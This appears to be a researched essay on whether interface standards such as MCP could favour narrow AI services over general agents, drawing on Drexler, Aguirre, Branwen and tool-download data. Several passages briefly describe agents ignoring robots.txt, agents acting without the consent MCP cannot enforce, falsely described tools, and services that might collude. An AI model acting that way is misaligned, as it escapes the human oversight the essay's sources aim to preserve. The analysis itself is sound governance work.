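# Could interoperability standards for AI tools steer the field away from general agents?

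## General agents, narrow AI services and interface standards

A general agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps, with little supervision, across many kinds of task. A narrow AI service performs one bounded kind of task, such as translating documents or reading X-rays. Companies sell both, but since about 2025 the largest developers have put much of their effort into general agents. Some AI risk researchers would prefer advanced AI to consist of many narrow services that people combine as needed.

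Services from different makers combine easily only if they share an interface standard, or protocol, which is a published rule for how separate systems exchange requests and results. Protocols might therefore matter for AI safety. If a good one made narrow services easy to combine, customers might have less reason to want general agents, and the industry might build fewer. Whether this would happen depends on what a standard controls and on what separates a general agent from other kinds of AI.

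### Autonomy, generality and capability

A system can be called an agent without being general. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveyed how researchers use and measure the term and found no standard definition, even among the leading companies. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition depends on whether a language model (an AI model trained on text) directs its own process and tool use. Neither definition requires a system to do many kinds of task, so a program that only rebooks cancelled flights could meet both. Such a program would probably not worry people who want to steer the field away from general agents.

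In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) rates AI systems on three properties, each a matter of degree. Autonomy is independence of action. Generality is breadth of scope and the ability to adapt to new tasks. Capability, which Aguirre calls intelligence, is competence at cognitive tasks. He uses AGI, which normally stands for "artificial general intelligence", to mean autonomous, general and intelligent, and sees the danger in systems that rate high on all three.

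Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) adopt the scheme in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors. Their examples show that a system can have some of the properties without the others. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has high capability but little of the other properties. A robotic lawn mower has only autonomy. A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would have both autonomy and capability, but they still rate its risk of escaping human control as negligible because it could only drive.

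Four more familiar systems fall on the scheme roughly like this:

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Picks every move, but only inside a game | One game | Beyond any human player |
| Translation service | Low: returns a text and stops | One kind of task | High at that task |
| Chatbot that only answers | Low: the user takes any action | Very wide | High but uneven |
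| Personal agent of 2026 | High, within the accounts it can reach | Very wide | High but uneven |

Autonomy is easy to tolerate in a system that only plays a board game. A chess engine's moves may surprise everybody, but as Aguirre points out, it will not generally do anything but play chess. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade systems on scales from zero to five and give the Go-playing program AlphaGo a three for autonomy and a one for generality.

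The translation service may offer customers one bounded task while running on a general language model that could draft a contract equally well. A market full of narrow services could therefore run on a handful of very general models. Aguirre uses "narrow AI" more strictly, to mean a system trained for a particular task or a small set of them.

A personal agent differs from a chatbot mainly in that it acts on its answers. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate ChatGPT-3.5, which could not act online, at two for autonomy and three for generality. They rate Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later model assessed with tools such as control of a web browser, at three for both. The personal agents of 2026 are more autonomous still. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) describes agents that can send an email, search an online marketplace or carry out a financial transaction, often with relatively little human oversight.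 Users can direct OpenAI's personal agent, called a dot, by text message, with the same memory and plugins (links to outside services) as in the app, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. In a related OpenAI product, the system decides when to consult a plugin unless the user points it at one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*. General systems now act on their own at least for errands like these, whereas when Aguirre wrote in March 2025 they mostly did not, largely because they were not competent enough to be trusted with complex actions.

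Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat tools, memory and reasoning as additions that can each change an agent's profile. Stein separates tools from autonomy, arguing that tools determine an agent's action space, the set of things it can do in the world, while autonomy depends on how somebody configures the system. Apple's Siri asks its user about most steps, whereas Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run through many steps from one instruction if its settings allow. Stein's distinction is more useful here, and it is a problem for anyone who hopes to steer the field with a protocol. A rule about connecting tools affects the action space, but whoever runs the agent still controls the autonomy setting.

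The alternative to general agents is Tool AI, which is kept under human direction by limiting its autonomy, generality or capability. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre considers systems with only one of these properties the least problematic. Examples are an auction-bidding bot (autonomous), a small language model (general) and AlphaGo (capable). Systems with two have wider uses and need much more care. The case for limits is that they make a system more predictable. A narrow system's results can surprise its makers, but they know in advance what sort of thing it does and in what domain, whereas the makers of a general-purpose system may know neither.

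The boundary of Tool AI is less firm than the list suggests. Aguirre's examples include advanced coding assistants, which can become fairly autonomous agents through a change of settings. The idea still has support. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit, published a Tool AI scenario by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, and nearly every expert interviewed for it preferred such a future, at least for the near term. These experts had agreed to help with a scenario on the subject, so their preference is weak evidence of what the wider field thinks.

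### What a standard fixes and what it leaves open

An interface standard for AI services usually specifies the form of a message, how one system discovers what others offer, and who has permission to use what. In the *AI-Tool Interaction Protocol*, from the Zitnik Lab at Harvard Medical School, each request consists of only a name and some arguments. To count the reactions on record for aspirin, an AI system sends the name of the counting service and the single argument "aspirin". A request to predict how a small molecule docks with a protein has the same form, with a different name and two arguments. To discover services relevant to a job, the AI system uses a separate operation called "find tool". Stein illustrates permissions with ChatGPT, which can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user switches on a tool for it or supplies the login details that a more general tool would need.

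Email has worked the same way for decades. Its standards specify how a message identifies its sender, recipient and subject, and how a sending computer finds the machine that receives mail for a given address. A mail provider normally asks for a password before it sends anything in a customer's name. The standards don't specify what the message is about, which program displays it or who wrote it. A person, a shop's mailing software and an AI agent can all send email in the same format, and the format doesn't have to show which of them sent it.

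A common message format allows composition, which means combining several services to do a task that none of them does alone. Suppose a researcher wants a new drug for high blood pressure. One of the Zitnik Lab's services lists proteins associated with the disease. The researcher sends one of those proteins and a candidate molecule to the docking service, then queries the safety service for reactions that doctors and patients have reported to a similar drug already on sale. The orchestrator chooses the order of these steps and carries the results from one to the next. It may be a person, an ordinary program or an AI model, and the message format is the same in every case. The same three requests that a researcher makes when using the services as tools become steps in an agent's work when a general model is the orchestrator.

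Aguirre's version of Tool AI allows for composite systems that are highly general and highly capable, even though none of their components would come close to AGI. The safety of such a system then depends on control. For Aguirre, this means that people make the key decisions and that any autonomous part comes with a probabilistic guarantee about what it will and won't do, and message formats provide neither.

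A shared format also doesn't keep the services narrow. Stein collected 177,436 tools published for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the predominant standard for connecting AI agents to tools. They range from tools that do one thing, such as sending cryptocurrency, to tools that let an agent control a whole computer through its mouse and keyboard.

Standards also differ in where their authority comes from. A de facto standard becomes common through use, without a formal body's decision. MCP became one after its makers designed it to let one desktop app open local files and simple tools, according to *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). A formal standard is drafted and approved through the procedures of a recognised body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A de facto standard can become a formal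 one, as the PDF did when ISO adopted it in 2008, fifteen years after Adobe released it. Compliance with either kind is voluntary unless a government writes the standard into law, as Britain did with its three-pin plug, which most household appliances sold there must have.

### Three ways a standard could steer an industry

A protocol steers the field only if it changes what developers build. A rise in the number of narrow services would not show this if the number of general agents grew just as fast. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) grants that high capability can in theory be separated from agency, but expects systems to keep becoming more autonomous because of economic pressure to cut human oversight. A protocol meant to favour narrow services would have to work against that pressure, and it could do so in three different ways.

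One way standards could steer the field is by making AI tools cheaper to connect. Without a shared protocol, each pairing of an application with a service needs its own connector, so 20 applications and 50 services need 20 × 50 = 1,000 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each service implements the standard once, and the total falls to 20 + 50 = 70. Savings on that scale can change what people build, but they steer the field only if they favour one design over its rivals. A general agent that calls all 50 services also saves on connectors, and this calculation doesn't show whether it saves more or less than a narrow design would.

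The people who write a standard could also use it to exclude certain designs. They might require every request to name one task from a fixed list, or require a person's approval for every purchase, and block any system that ignored the rule. Somebody would then have to run a conformance test, which checks that a product follows the standard, and the network would need enough users that developers would lose something by being shut out. Compliance is patchy where nothing enforces the rule. Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to leave alone, but Casper and colleagues note that some popular agent systems fail to respect it.

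Finally, a standard could influence the field if a law or a buyer enforced it. A hospital might buy only diagnostic software that meets the standard, or a statute might reduce the liability of firms that comply. Aguirre's own programme relies on law. It would cap the computation used to train and run AI, impose strict liability on developers whose systems combine all three properties at a high level, and offer exemptions from that liability, called safe harbours, for more limited systems. The programme does not depend on a protocol, but a court would need to know what counts as a limited system, and lawmakers could take that definition from a technical standard.

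There are three views of what a shared protocol would do. The first is that it would favour narrow services, because customers could assemble the breadth they need from specialised parts, as in Eric Drexler's model of AI as a collection of services and, more recently, in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026). The second is that it would strengthen general agents, because every service that adopts a protocol such as MCP becomes another tool that agents can use. The third is that narrow services versus general agents is a false choice, because services that can find one another and hand over tasks, as Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets AI agents do, would together amount to a general agent.

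## The case that a shared protocol would favour narrow services

Most of the case for narrow services goes back to Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology. Much writing about AI risk before 2019 imagined a single agent that improves itself, becomes far more capable than people and pursues its own goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argued that before any such agent appeared, developers would probably automate one task after another, including the tasks of AI research, until AI services covered nearly everything people wanted done. He called this comprehensive AI services.

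Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which builds general agents, credits Drexler in the newsletter *Import AI 441* (2026) with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first encounter powerful AI as a collection of services.

### General capability without a general agent

Drexler (2018), in a talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, said that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" plays the role that "general" plays in AGI. Suppose a grower asks for a service that can spot disease in a vineyard from drone photographs, and none exists. A development service works out what the grower needs, collects photographs, trains and tests a model, and offers it as a new service. The collection of services can now do one more thing, although none of the older services has become broader. If this happens often enough, the collection can do, or learn to do, whatever customers ask.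 General capability is then a property of the whole system of services. Drexler expects even the development service, which seems broader than the others, to delegate to narrower services that choose a model's architecture or training method.

Agents exist in this world as products. A self-driving car has to plan and act, but only to complete a journey. Drexler's services do narrow jobs, though they may have very broad knowledge. He gives a translator as an example of a very capable system that is not an agent. Knowing chemistry, history and what motivates people would help it translate a chemistry textbook or a novel superbly. It could know more about the world than any human and still only take in text and return text.

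Section 12 of Drexler's 2019 report is titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value". He uses "AGI agents" to mean self-modifying systems with broad goals of their own. He rejects two arguments that such agents are unavoidable. One is that AI capable of improving AI would turn into an agent. He replies that AI research consists of technical tasks that separate tools can automate, so the technology can improve ever faster without any system rewriting itself. He cites AI systems that, by 2018, already designed neural networks better than human designers did.

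The other reason was that general agents would be too useful to resist. Drexler answers that customers value AI for what it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and care about the scope, quality and reliability of the service and the time, money and effort it takes to get it. If services cover every task, an agent that also covers every task adds nothing. This is partly true by definition, since "comprehensive" means that nothing is missing. Drexler says as much when he argues that to suggest an AGI agent could offer more is to misunderstand his model or to reject it. The open questions are whether services will become comprehensive and how their price would compare with an agent's.

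A questioner at Drexler's talk asked whether a system with both general learning and universal competence would be more useful than one with only one of them. Drexler answered that agents are great, and that the question is what kind and for what scope. He doubted that it made sense to train one system on organic chemistry, ancient Greek and tennis-playing robots, because he couldn't see a single measure of success that would cover all three. He thought people would want a system to offer them options before it took any important action.

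The services model also has safety advantages. People can test each component separately, limit the information it receives and reuse the ones that have proved reliable. They can also set services against each other, with one proposing a design and another looking for faults in it. Drexler argues that these checks depend on diversity, because systems that share the same knowledge and objectives may fail together or collude. Diversity is harder to achieve when many services run on the same few language models. If a hospital buys a diagnostic service and a checking service from different companies, both may use the same model.

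Drexler's evidence for specialisation comes largely from human organisations. A company trains its chemists and accountants separately because neither group needs much of the other's knowledge, and whoever coordinates them needs only a little of each. He found the same pattern inside neural networks. A 2017 translation system contained thousands of small "expert" networks, and a managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. During training, the experts came to specialise in different features of language without being assigned any. This is good evidence that dividing labour helps, but weaker evidence for a market in services, because one developer trained all the experts together and no outside firm could have offered a replacement for one.

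### How a request would find its services

With thousands of services on offer, something has to direct each request to the right one. Drexler suggested using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network assigns to an item so that similar items get similar vectors. Some image search systems place photographs and captions in one shared space, where the photographs nearest a caption are the ones that fit it. Drexler proposed doing the same with tasks and services, placing each service close to the tasks it does well.

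Suppose a clinic in Lisbon wants a six-year-old's chest X-ray checked for pneumonia and the findings reported in Portuguese. A coordinating service, the orchestrator, splits the request into two tasks: examine the image, then translate the findings. It describes the first task by its type (vision), its subject (a child's chest), the output it needs (suspicious areas marked on the image) and its constraints (high reliability, an answer within a minute). A network turns that description into a vector. Real vectors have tens to thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses three, *q* = (0.8, 0.6, 0).

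Each service already has a vector *s* of its own. The coordinating service compares the two by cosine similarity, which is their inner product divided by their lengths:

sim(*q*, *s*) = (*q* · *s*) / (|*q*| |*s*|)

A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way. In a space with many dimensions, two vectors chosen at random usually score close to 0. All the vectors below have length 1, so the similarity is the sum of the products.

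| Service | Vector | Similarity to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Reader of adult chest X-rays | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96 |
| Classifier for everyday photographs | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 + 0 + 0 = 0.64 |
| Translator of contracts | (0, 0, 1) | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |

The X-ray reader ranks first, although the coordinating service can still apply criteria that distance captures poorly, such as price. But this reader was trained on X-rays of adults, and the patient is six. Drexler pictures services as tiles covering a space of possible tasks, with larger tiles for broader services and gaps where no service exists yet. The clinic's request falls in a gap close to the X-ray reader's tile.

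He proposes two fallbacks for such cases. A training service could adapt the adult reader using a set of children's X-rays. The first customer would have to wait, and somebody would have to pay for the data and computation, but later customers could use the adapted reader as an ordinary service. If adaptation failed, the request would go to a slower and more expensive research service, which could search for a new architecture or training method. Once a suitable reader has examined the image, the coordinating service finds a medical translator in the same way, passes it the findings and returns the Portuguese text to the clinic.

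The search was feasible even then. Drexler cites a 2017 algorithm that could find 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors within milliseconds on one processor. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, was using it to recommend products from billions of items.

The shared space would be harder to build. Drexler imagines training the components that request services together with those that provide them, so that their vectors line up and the distance between them predicts performance. One company can do that for its own products, but competitors would need somebody to run the space, measure how well rivals' services perform and stop sellers from exaggerating what theirs can do. Besides a common message format, a protocol that supported Drexler's matching would need a common way to describe tasks and a trusted record of results.

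Matching by distance does not favour small tiles either. A general language model is one very large tile, and a good search would return it for both of the clinic's tasks if it did them as well as the specialists did.

### From cheap composition to fewer general agents

Drexler describes a world in which services make general agents less valuable. The claim that a protocol could steer the industry towards that world takes five premises:

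1. A shared protocol makes composition cheap.
2. Combined services then do most of the work that customers pay AI to do.
3. Buyers prefer combined services to general agents because they are cheaper and easier to audit.
4. Investment follows the buyers.
5. Investment in general agents falls.

The argument in this form is a reconstruction. Drexler's discussions of agents, specialisation and task matching don't propose using a protocol to steer the field away from general agents, and neither does Aguirre's chapter on Tool AI. Each supplies some of the premises, and a few come from neither.

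A shared protocol would clearly save money on connectors, and the best reason to expect that saving to favour narrow services is that the cost of connectors weighs most on small suppliers. A firm with an excellent tool for reading children's X-rays can't afford to write a separate connector for every hospital system, but it can afford to implement one standard. A large company with a general agent could have paid for the connectors anyway. Drexler doesn't make this point, but he does observe that if AI learned to write "glue code", the code that joins one program to another, it would make different systems easier to integrate. That would produce much of the same saving without a standard, so the better AI gets at writing connectors, the less difference a protocol can make.

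Drexler holds that services could eventually provide every capability at a superhuman level, but he doesn't forecast their share of the market. His case for specialisation is strongest for jobs whose parts depend little on each other, such as a chemical company's laboratory work and its accounting. It is weaker for a job such as writing a novel, where a change in one chapter can affect all the others. His examples don't settle how much paid work has such loosely connected parts, which is an empirical question.

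Drexler argues that narrow services are easier to audit than general agents, which could lead buyers to prefer the narrow services. A hospital could test an X-ray reader on a thousand images with known diagnoses and, if it did badly, replace it without changing the hospital's translation service. On cost, he argues that services can grow out of ordinary research and development, whereas a self-improving agent would require conceptual breakthroughs.

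Aguirre cites Drexler's model with approval in *Keep the Future Human* but grants that modular systems might take more engineering effort than a single network trained with massive computation. He proposes a legal limit on computation, which would make the modular approach more practical. He also notes that high running costs already push companies towards smaller, more specialised models. However, developers make many of these by distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, so customers who buy the small model help pay for the large one.

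**Investment follows the buyers.** This is ordinary economics, and neither Drexler nor Aguirre argues for it in general. Drexler says that military and economic competition doesn't in itself require open-ended agents, though scientific curiosity and old ambitions will encourage people to build them. Aguirre expects companies to redirect their money towards smaller and more varied systems, but only after a cap on computation has stopped them from making models ever bigger. But investors also bet on future products, so a venture fund might back general agents for years while nearly all customers bought narrow services.

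Drexler only partly supports the idea that services would reduce investment in general agents. He writes that services can "reduce the practical incentives" for building dangerous agents, but he also expects people to build AGI "unless actively prevented", because many want to and highly capable services would help them.

Better services reduce both the extra value of a general agent and the cost of building one, which have opposite effects on the incentive to build it. Suppose that a general agent would be worth $100 million more to a company than the tools it already has, but would cost $120 million to build. The company won't build it. Suppose better services then cut the agent's extra value to $30 million, because they already do most of what it would do, and cut the cost of building it to $20 million. The agent is now worth building. The incentive falls only if services reduce the agent's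 extra value by more than they reduce its cost, and Drexler gives no reason to think that they would.

Bayesian Investor's blog post *Agenty AGI How Tempting* (2022) discusses the same difficulty. The blogger was tempted by the view that developers would want fairly agent-like systems at about the time that services reached human level, but moved somewhat towards Drexler on the thought that intelligence and agency are independent and that intelligence is the hard part. The same thought also supports the opposite view, because a developer who can get intelligence from services then has little left to do to make an agent. A summary posted with *How and why to read Drexler on AI* lists when people might still want agents as one of the questions that Drexler's more recent work leaves underexplored.

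### What language models changed

The 2019 report came out a month before OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. Drexler had expected specialised services to run on specialised systems, but by 2023, when he reviewed the report section by section, a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions.

He thought the services model still held despite this. Developers still adapted general models to particular jobs through further training or instructions, and the adapted versions performed better, cost less and behaved more reliably. But he made two concessions that matter for the steering argument. General agents might be more directly accessible than he had thought, and he thought developers would probably build them. Language models had also significantly, though not decisively, weakened his claim that putting broad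 abilities into one system only hides the complexity. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents were more valuable or safer than the alternatives, and attributed some of their appeal to inertia and bragging rights.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* is more critical of the 2019 report on comprehensive AI services (CAIS), though its writer still agreed with much of the report. It argues that the report neglected foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many uses. The report had given the writer the impression, perhaps unintentionally, that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy.

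In such an economy a protocol would be extremely valuable, because almost any larger job would involve connecting models from different makers. A foundation model can do much of that work within a single system. It can read a letter in German, summarise it and draft a reply in English without a connector. It still needs a connector to reach things it doesn't contain, such as a patient's records, a bank account or a laboratory instrument. Services that provide this access have at least as much to gain from a protocol as services that sell a narrow kind of intelligence, and a general agent can use them as easily as any other client.

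Drexler also expected the services that deal directly with people to evolve towards "functional equivalents of aligned, general agents". He thought their internal structure would still make them easier to monitor and correct. But customers might not be able to tell these services from general agents, and would then have little reason to prefer the services except price or an auditor's assurance.

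### Separating roles

Drexler's later proposal, the open agency model, depends less on narrow systems. It divides a large task into roles. To build a factory, for example, people state the goal and the budget, and generative models propose a variety of plans. Other models criticise and compare the plans, most of which are discarded. People then choose one, and task-oriented agents carry it out in steps, each with a schedule and a budget, while separate systems monitor the results so that people can revise the plan. A unitary agent would instead do the planning, choosing and acting internally, where outsiders might not be able to follow it.

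The model specifies roles but not the kind of system that fills them. Drexler stresses that large and arbitrarily capable models could perform any or all of them. A developer can therefore use one general model throughout and still keep the roles apart, which resolves much of the difficulty that language models caused for the 2019 report. But safety now comes from written plans, limited budgets and independent critics rather than from narrow components. For quick, narrow tasks such as driving a car, Drexler accepts that a single agent may be efficient and unproblematic.

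Drexler gives standards no role in this, but they could have one, since plans have to pass between systems in a form that the next system can act on. A protocol could require each plan to list its steps, its spending limit and the person who approved it. This would encourage developers to keep planning separate from action, but not to make the underlying models narrower. The protocol would therefore steer the field towards a different goal from the one in the five premises.

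### Tool AI and the role of standards

The standards that supporters of Tool AI call for are about safety. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre calls for limits on computation, along with standards and certification regimes to keep AI products useful to their users and not exploitative. He also warns that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. A rule that only affected how services connect would not address that problem.

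The Future of Life Institute, where Aguirre works, sets out the most detailed version in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025). It proposes legal duties that depend on how many of three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) a system has to a high degree. A system strong in none of them would face no requirements. A system strong in one, such as AlphaFold, would need safety audits by national authorities. The developer of a system strong in two would have to register before training and show that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level. The institute puts OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from around the time of the proposal, in this group. A system strong in all three would need approval before training and a mathematical proof that people can control it. The proposal would also prohibit all training above a fixed amount of computation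 until countries agreed to lift the cap.

These rules would directly affect the last premise. Each additional property would cost the developer more, so investment might shift towards narrower systems even if buyers preferred general agents. This would require legislation, which a protocol's supporters might hope to avoid. The institute argues that voluntary commitments aren't enough, because competition rewards companies that abandon them. Companies could also abandon a voluntary protocol if following it meant giving up a profitable product.

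The Foresight Institute published its Tool AI scenario in 2025, alongside one about decentralised and defensive technology. The Tool AI scenario explores whether advanced systems with limited agency could deliver many of the benefits people expect from AGI. The contributors included Aguirre and researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The institute's launch announcement doesn't mention protocols or interface standards.

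In the discussion below the announcement, a reader was surprised that the experts preferred Tool AI, since only one of 39 votes in a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum had gone to banning AI agents. A reply on behalf of the project explained that people had seen Tool AI as a great solution but "mostly interim", a way to keep AGI as an option for later. Anyone who wants Tool AI only temporarily has reason to be wary of building it into a protocol, because protocols can last for decades, as email's basic formats have. Companies that had organised their products around narrow services would also have a financial interest in keeping the protocol as it was.

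The scenario *AI in 2035* comes closer to the idea that standards could steer the field away from general agents. In it, governments promote open standards and interoperability while the race to build AGI loses legitimacy. But the scenario assumes from the start that there will be no fundamental leaps towards AGI. The standards therefore help shape an industry in which general agents have already disappointed, and the scenario offers no evidence that a protocol could draw investment away from agents that work.

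## The case that shared protocols strengthen general agents

Anthropic designed MCP with general models in mind. When it released the protocol in November 2024, even the most sophisticated models lacked access to much of the data they needed, and developers had to build a custom connection to every new source. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) states that the aim was to help frontier models, the most capable general models, give better and more relevant responses.

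The second view of a protocol's effect starts from this history and from the fact that a general agent can use far more of the connected services than a narrow product can.

### How a model uses a tool through MCP

MCP divides the work among three kinds of program. The host is the application the user deals with, such as ChatGPT or a programming assistant, and it runs or calls a language model. A server offers tools from one source, such as a calendar or a database. The host creates a client for each server, a small connector that communicates only with that server.

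Suppose somebody asks ChatGPT for help preparing for a meeting, an example from the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). (The foundation now hosts MCP.) The answer may require the user's calendar, recent Slack messages, related emails and documents in Google Drive. The exchange goes roughly like this:

1. Each client sends its server a request called "tools/list". The server returns a list of its tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which specifies the arguments that the tool takes. A calendar tool might take two dates.
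2. The host gives the model these descriptions along with the user's request.
3. The model chooses a tool and fills in the arguments, here the date of the meeting.
4. The host may show the user the proposed call and ask for approval.
5. The client sends the server a "tools/call" request with the tool's name and arguments. The server runs the tool and returns the result.
6. The model reads the result, which names the people attending, and chooses the next tool, perhaps a search of emails from those people. When it has enough information, it answers.

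The third step favours general agents most. In an ordinary program, a programmer decides in advance when to query the calendar. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, describes MCP's tools as "model-controlled", which means the model can discover and call them based on its understanding of the request. An agent released in January can therefore use a tool published in June as soon as somebody connects the server, without anyone having planned for that combination.

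The model also connects the steps of a task. When an agent fills a shopping basket, the server returns an identifier for the basket, and the model has to include it in the next call. If the model requests a flight on a past date, the server returns an explanation of the mistake, and the model can try again. A more capable model can therefore do more with the same tools.

Under the Model Context Protocol's design principles, servers can stay simple. Each one focuses on a well-defined job, receives only the information it needs, and can't read the whole conversation or see into other servers. In this respect, they resemble Drexler's narrow services. The host keeps the full history and handles the complex orchestration, and in products such as ChatGPT it relies on a general model.

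Since November 2026, servers have also been able to send Claude "skills", which are instructions for longer jobs, and Claude has been able to hand servers tasks that take a long time to finish. Shopify's skills, for example, help Claude design and update a merchant's online store from start to finish. According to Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026), Claude can now work with a server more as it works with another agent. Skills give a general agent some of the specialised knowledge that is one of the main things a narrow product has to sell.

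### Consent depends on the host

MCP's maintainers recommend that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that the host ask for confirmation before operations. This advice is a "SHOULD", which in technical specifications of this kind marks a recommendation that developers can depart from if they have good reason, rather than a requirement, which is marked "MUST".

The overview of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is more strongly worded, stating that hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool. But this "must" is in lower case, and the overview defines the word as binding only in capitals. It also states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". A call can look the same to the server whether or not a person approved it. An agent can therefore work for hours without asking anyone and still meet the protocol's formal requirements.

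Since the July 2026 version, a server can respond to a call by requesting more input, such as confirmation, before it acts. Supabase, a database company, wants to use this to confirm the cost of a new project or to confirm a query that would delete data, according to the Model Context Protocol Blog (2026). The request still passes through the host, so the server has to trust the host to show it to a person. A server can also describe its own tools falsely, and clients must treat some of those descriptions as unreliable unless they trust the server.

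### Who saves the most

The usual arithmetic for a shared protocol, in which connections multiply without a standard and only add up with one, assumes that every application uses every tool. General agents might. A narrow service might use three tools, and the saving then looks very different. (An adapter is the code that makes one application or one tool follow the standard.)

| Applications | Custom connections | Adapters under a protocol |
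|---|---|---|
| Ten general agents using the same 200 tools | 2,000 | 210 |
| One general agent using 200 tools, and nine narrow services using three of them each | 227 | 210 |
| Ten narrow services using three different tools each | 30 | 40 |

In the last row, the protocol adds work. It would save work for narrow services if they used the same tools. For example, ten services that all used the same three tools would need 13 adapters instead of 30 connections. But most of the saving in the familiar calculation comes from applications broad enough to share many tools.

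The difference is just as large for a single developer. If tool owners write the servers, the maker of a general agent builds one adapter instead of 200 connections, and the maker of a narrow service builds one instead of three. A large AI company could perhaps have afforded 200 connections, but it could hardly have built one for every small firm's database and hobbyist's robot.

Tools also become more useful in combination. Three tools make three possible pairs, while 200 make 19,900 (200 × 199 / 2). Most of those pairs would be useless, but if one in a hundred were useful, the general agent could do 199 kinds of two-tool job without its developer having to think of any of them.

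Tools and general agents are what economists call complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable, as roads and cars do. When a complement becomes cheaper or more plentiful, demand for the main product normally rises. This would explain why Anthropic, which sells general models, gave its protocol away. Each server outsiders write makes Anthropic's models more useful at no cost to Anthropic, although it does the same for competitors' models.

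The number of tools a system can use is only a rough guide to who gains from shared protocols, though. A hospital might pay more for a radiology product that uses three tools perfectly than for an agent that uses 200 unreliably. The argument depends on how well general agents use the tools they can access, and on whether they need the protocol to access them.

### Branwen's argument that tools become agents

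The writer Gwern Branwen made a broader case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay older than MCP. Branwen considers a proposal to limit AI to classifying, predicting and advising, while people approve and carry out every action. Branwen expects AI limited in this way to be less intelligent, efficient and economically valuable than AI that acts on its own.

Refunds illustrate the economic half of the argument. Suppose a shop's AI system can prepare 1,000 refunds an hour, but a clerk can check and send only 60. The shop sends 60 an hour, however good the AI is. A competitor that lets its AI send refunds directly sends all 1,000, including some wrong ones. The competitor wins if mistakes are easy to reverse, but a human check may be worth the delay in work where each mistake could kill a patient or empty a pension fund.

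Branwen's claim about intelligence is more contentious. It depends on the idea that all problems are reinforcement-learning problems, which a system learns to solve by acting and receiving rewards. Even answering a question involves choices, such as what to look up and when to stop looking, and a system that learns to make those choices well should give better answers. Language models complicate this argument because they acquired much of their ability by predicting fixed text, but developers now add reinforcement learning to teach them to reason and use tools.

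*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a simpler account of the same pressure: AI companies are trying to make their systems act as agents because it makes business sense and users want it. Neither account depends on a protocol, so companies would face this pressure without MCP too. A protocol makes the pressure easier to act on, because a company whose chatbot only answers questions can let it take actions by connecting a few existing servers, often without training a new model.

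### What developers install

If Branwen is right, we should see people who connect AI to tools increasingly choose tools that take actions. The most thorough public evidence comes from Stein, whose collection of MCP tools covers the protocol's first 16 months, from November 2024 to February 2026.

Stein first collected 73,338 possible servers, mainly from GitHub, where developers share code, and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. Stein then removed duplicates and projects that no GitHub user had starred, and used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to check whether the rest were real servers. That left 19,388 servers, which together offered the 177,436 tools.

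The same model then classified the tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending a payment. The model also classified each server by generality. A narrow-purpose server gives access to a constrained environment, such as one company's ticket search, while a general-purpose server gives access to an unconstrained one, such as the whole web through a browser.

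To check the results, Stein asked fourteen people with relevant expertise to label 100 tools each. They agreed with the model 81% of the time about whether a tool perceived, reasoned or acted. Six experts assessed generality and agreed with the model on 72% of servers, which is only fair agreement after correcting for chance. The figures on generality are therefore less reliable than those on action.

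Stein estimated use by counting downloads from NPM and PyPI, the main public registries for JavaScript and Python packages. Download counts were available for 3,854 of the servers.

| Share of downloads | November 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Action tools | 27% | 65% |
| Action tools, among those published by registered companies | 21% | 71% |
| General-purpose tools | 41% | 50% |

At first, the growth in action tools came from extensions for particular software. Later, tools for operating a browser (such as Microsoft's Playwright server) or a whole computer took the largest share. The growth in action tools and the shift to general-purpose tools are closely connected. Of the downloads of general-purpose servers, 94% were of servers that could act, while 95% of downloaded perception tools were narrow.

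Developers kept publishing mostly narrow tools, as the first view would predict, while users shifted towards installing general-purpose ones. General-purpose servers stayed at about 21% of the total throughout. Over the whole period, general-purpose tools made up 14% of published tools but 45% of downloads.

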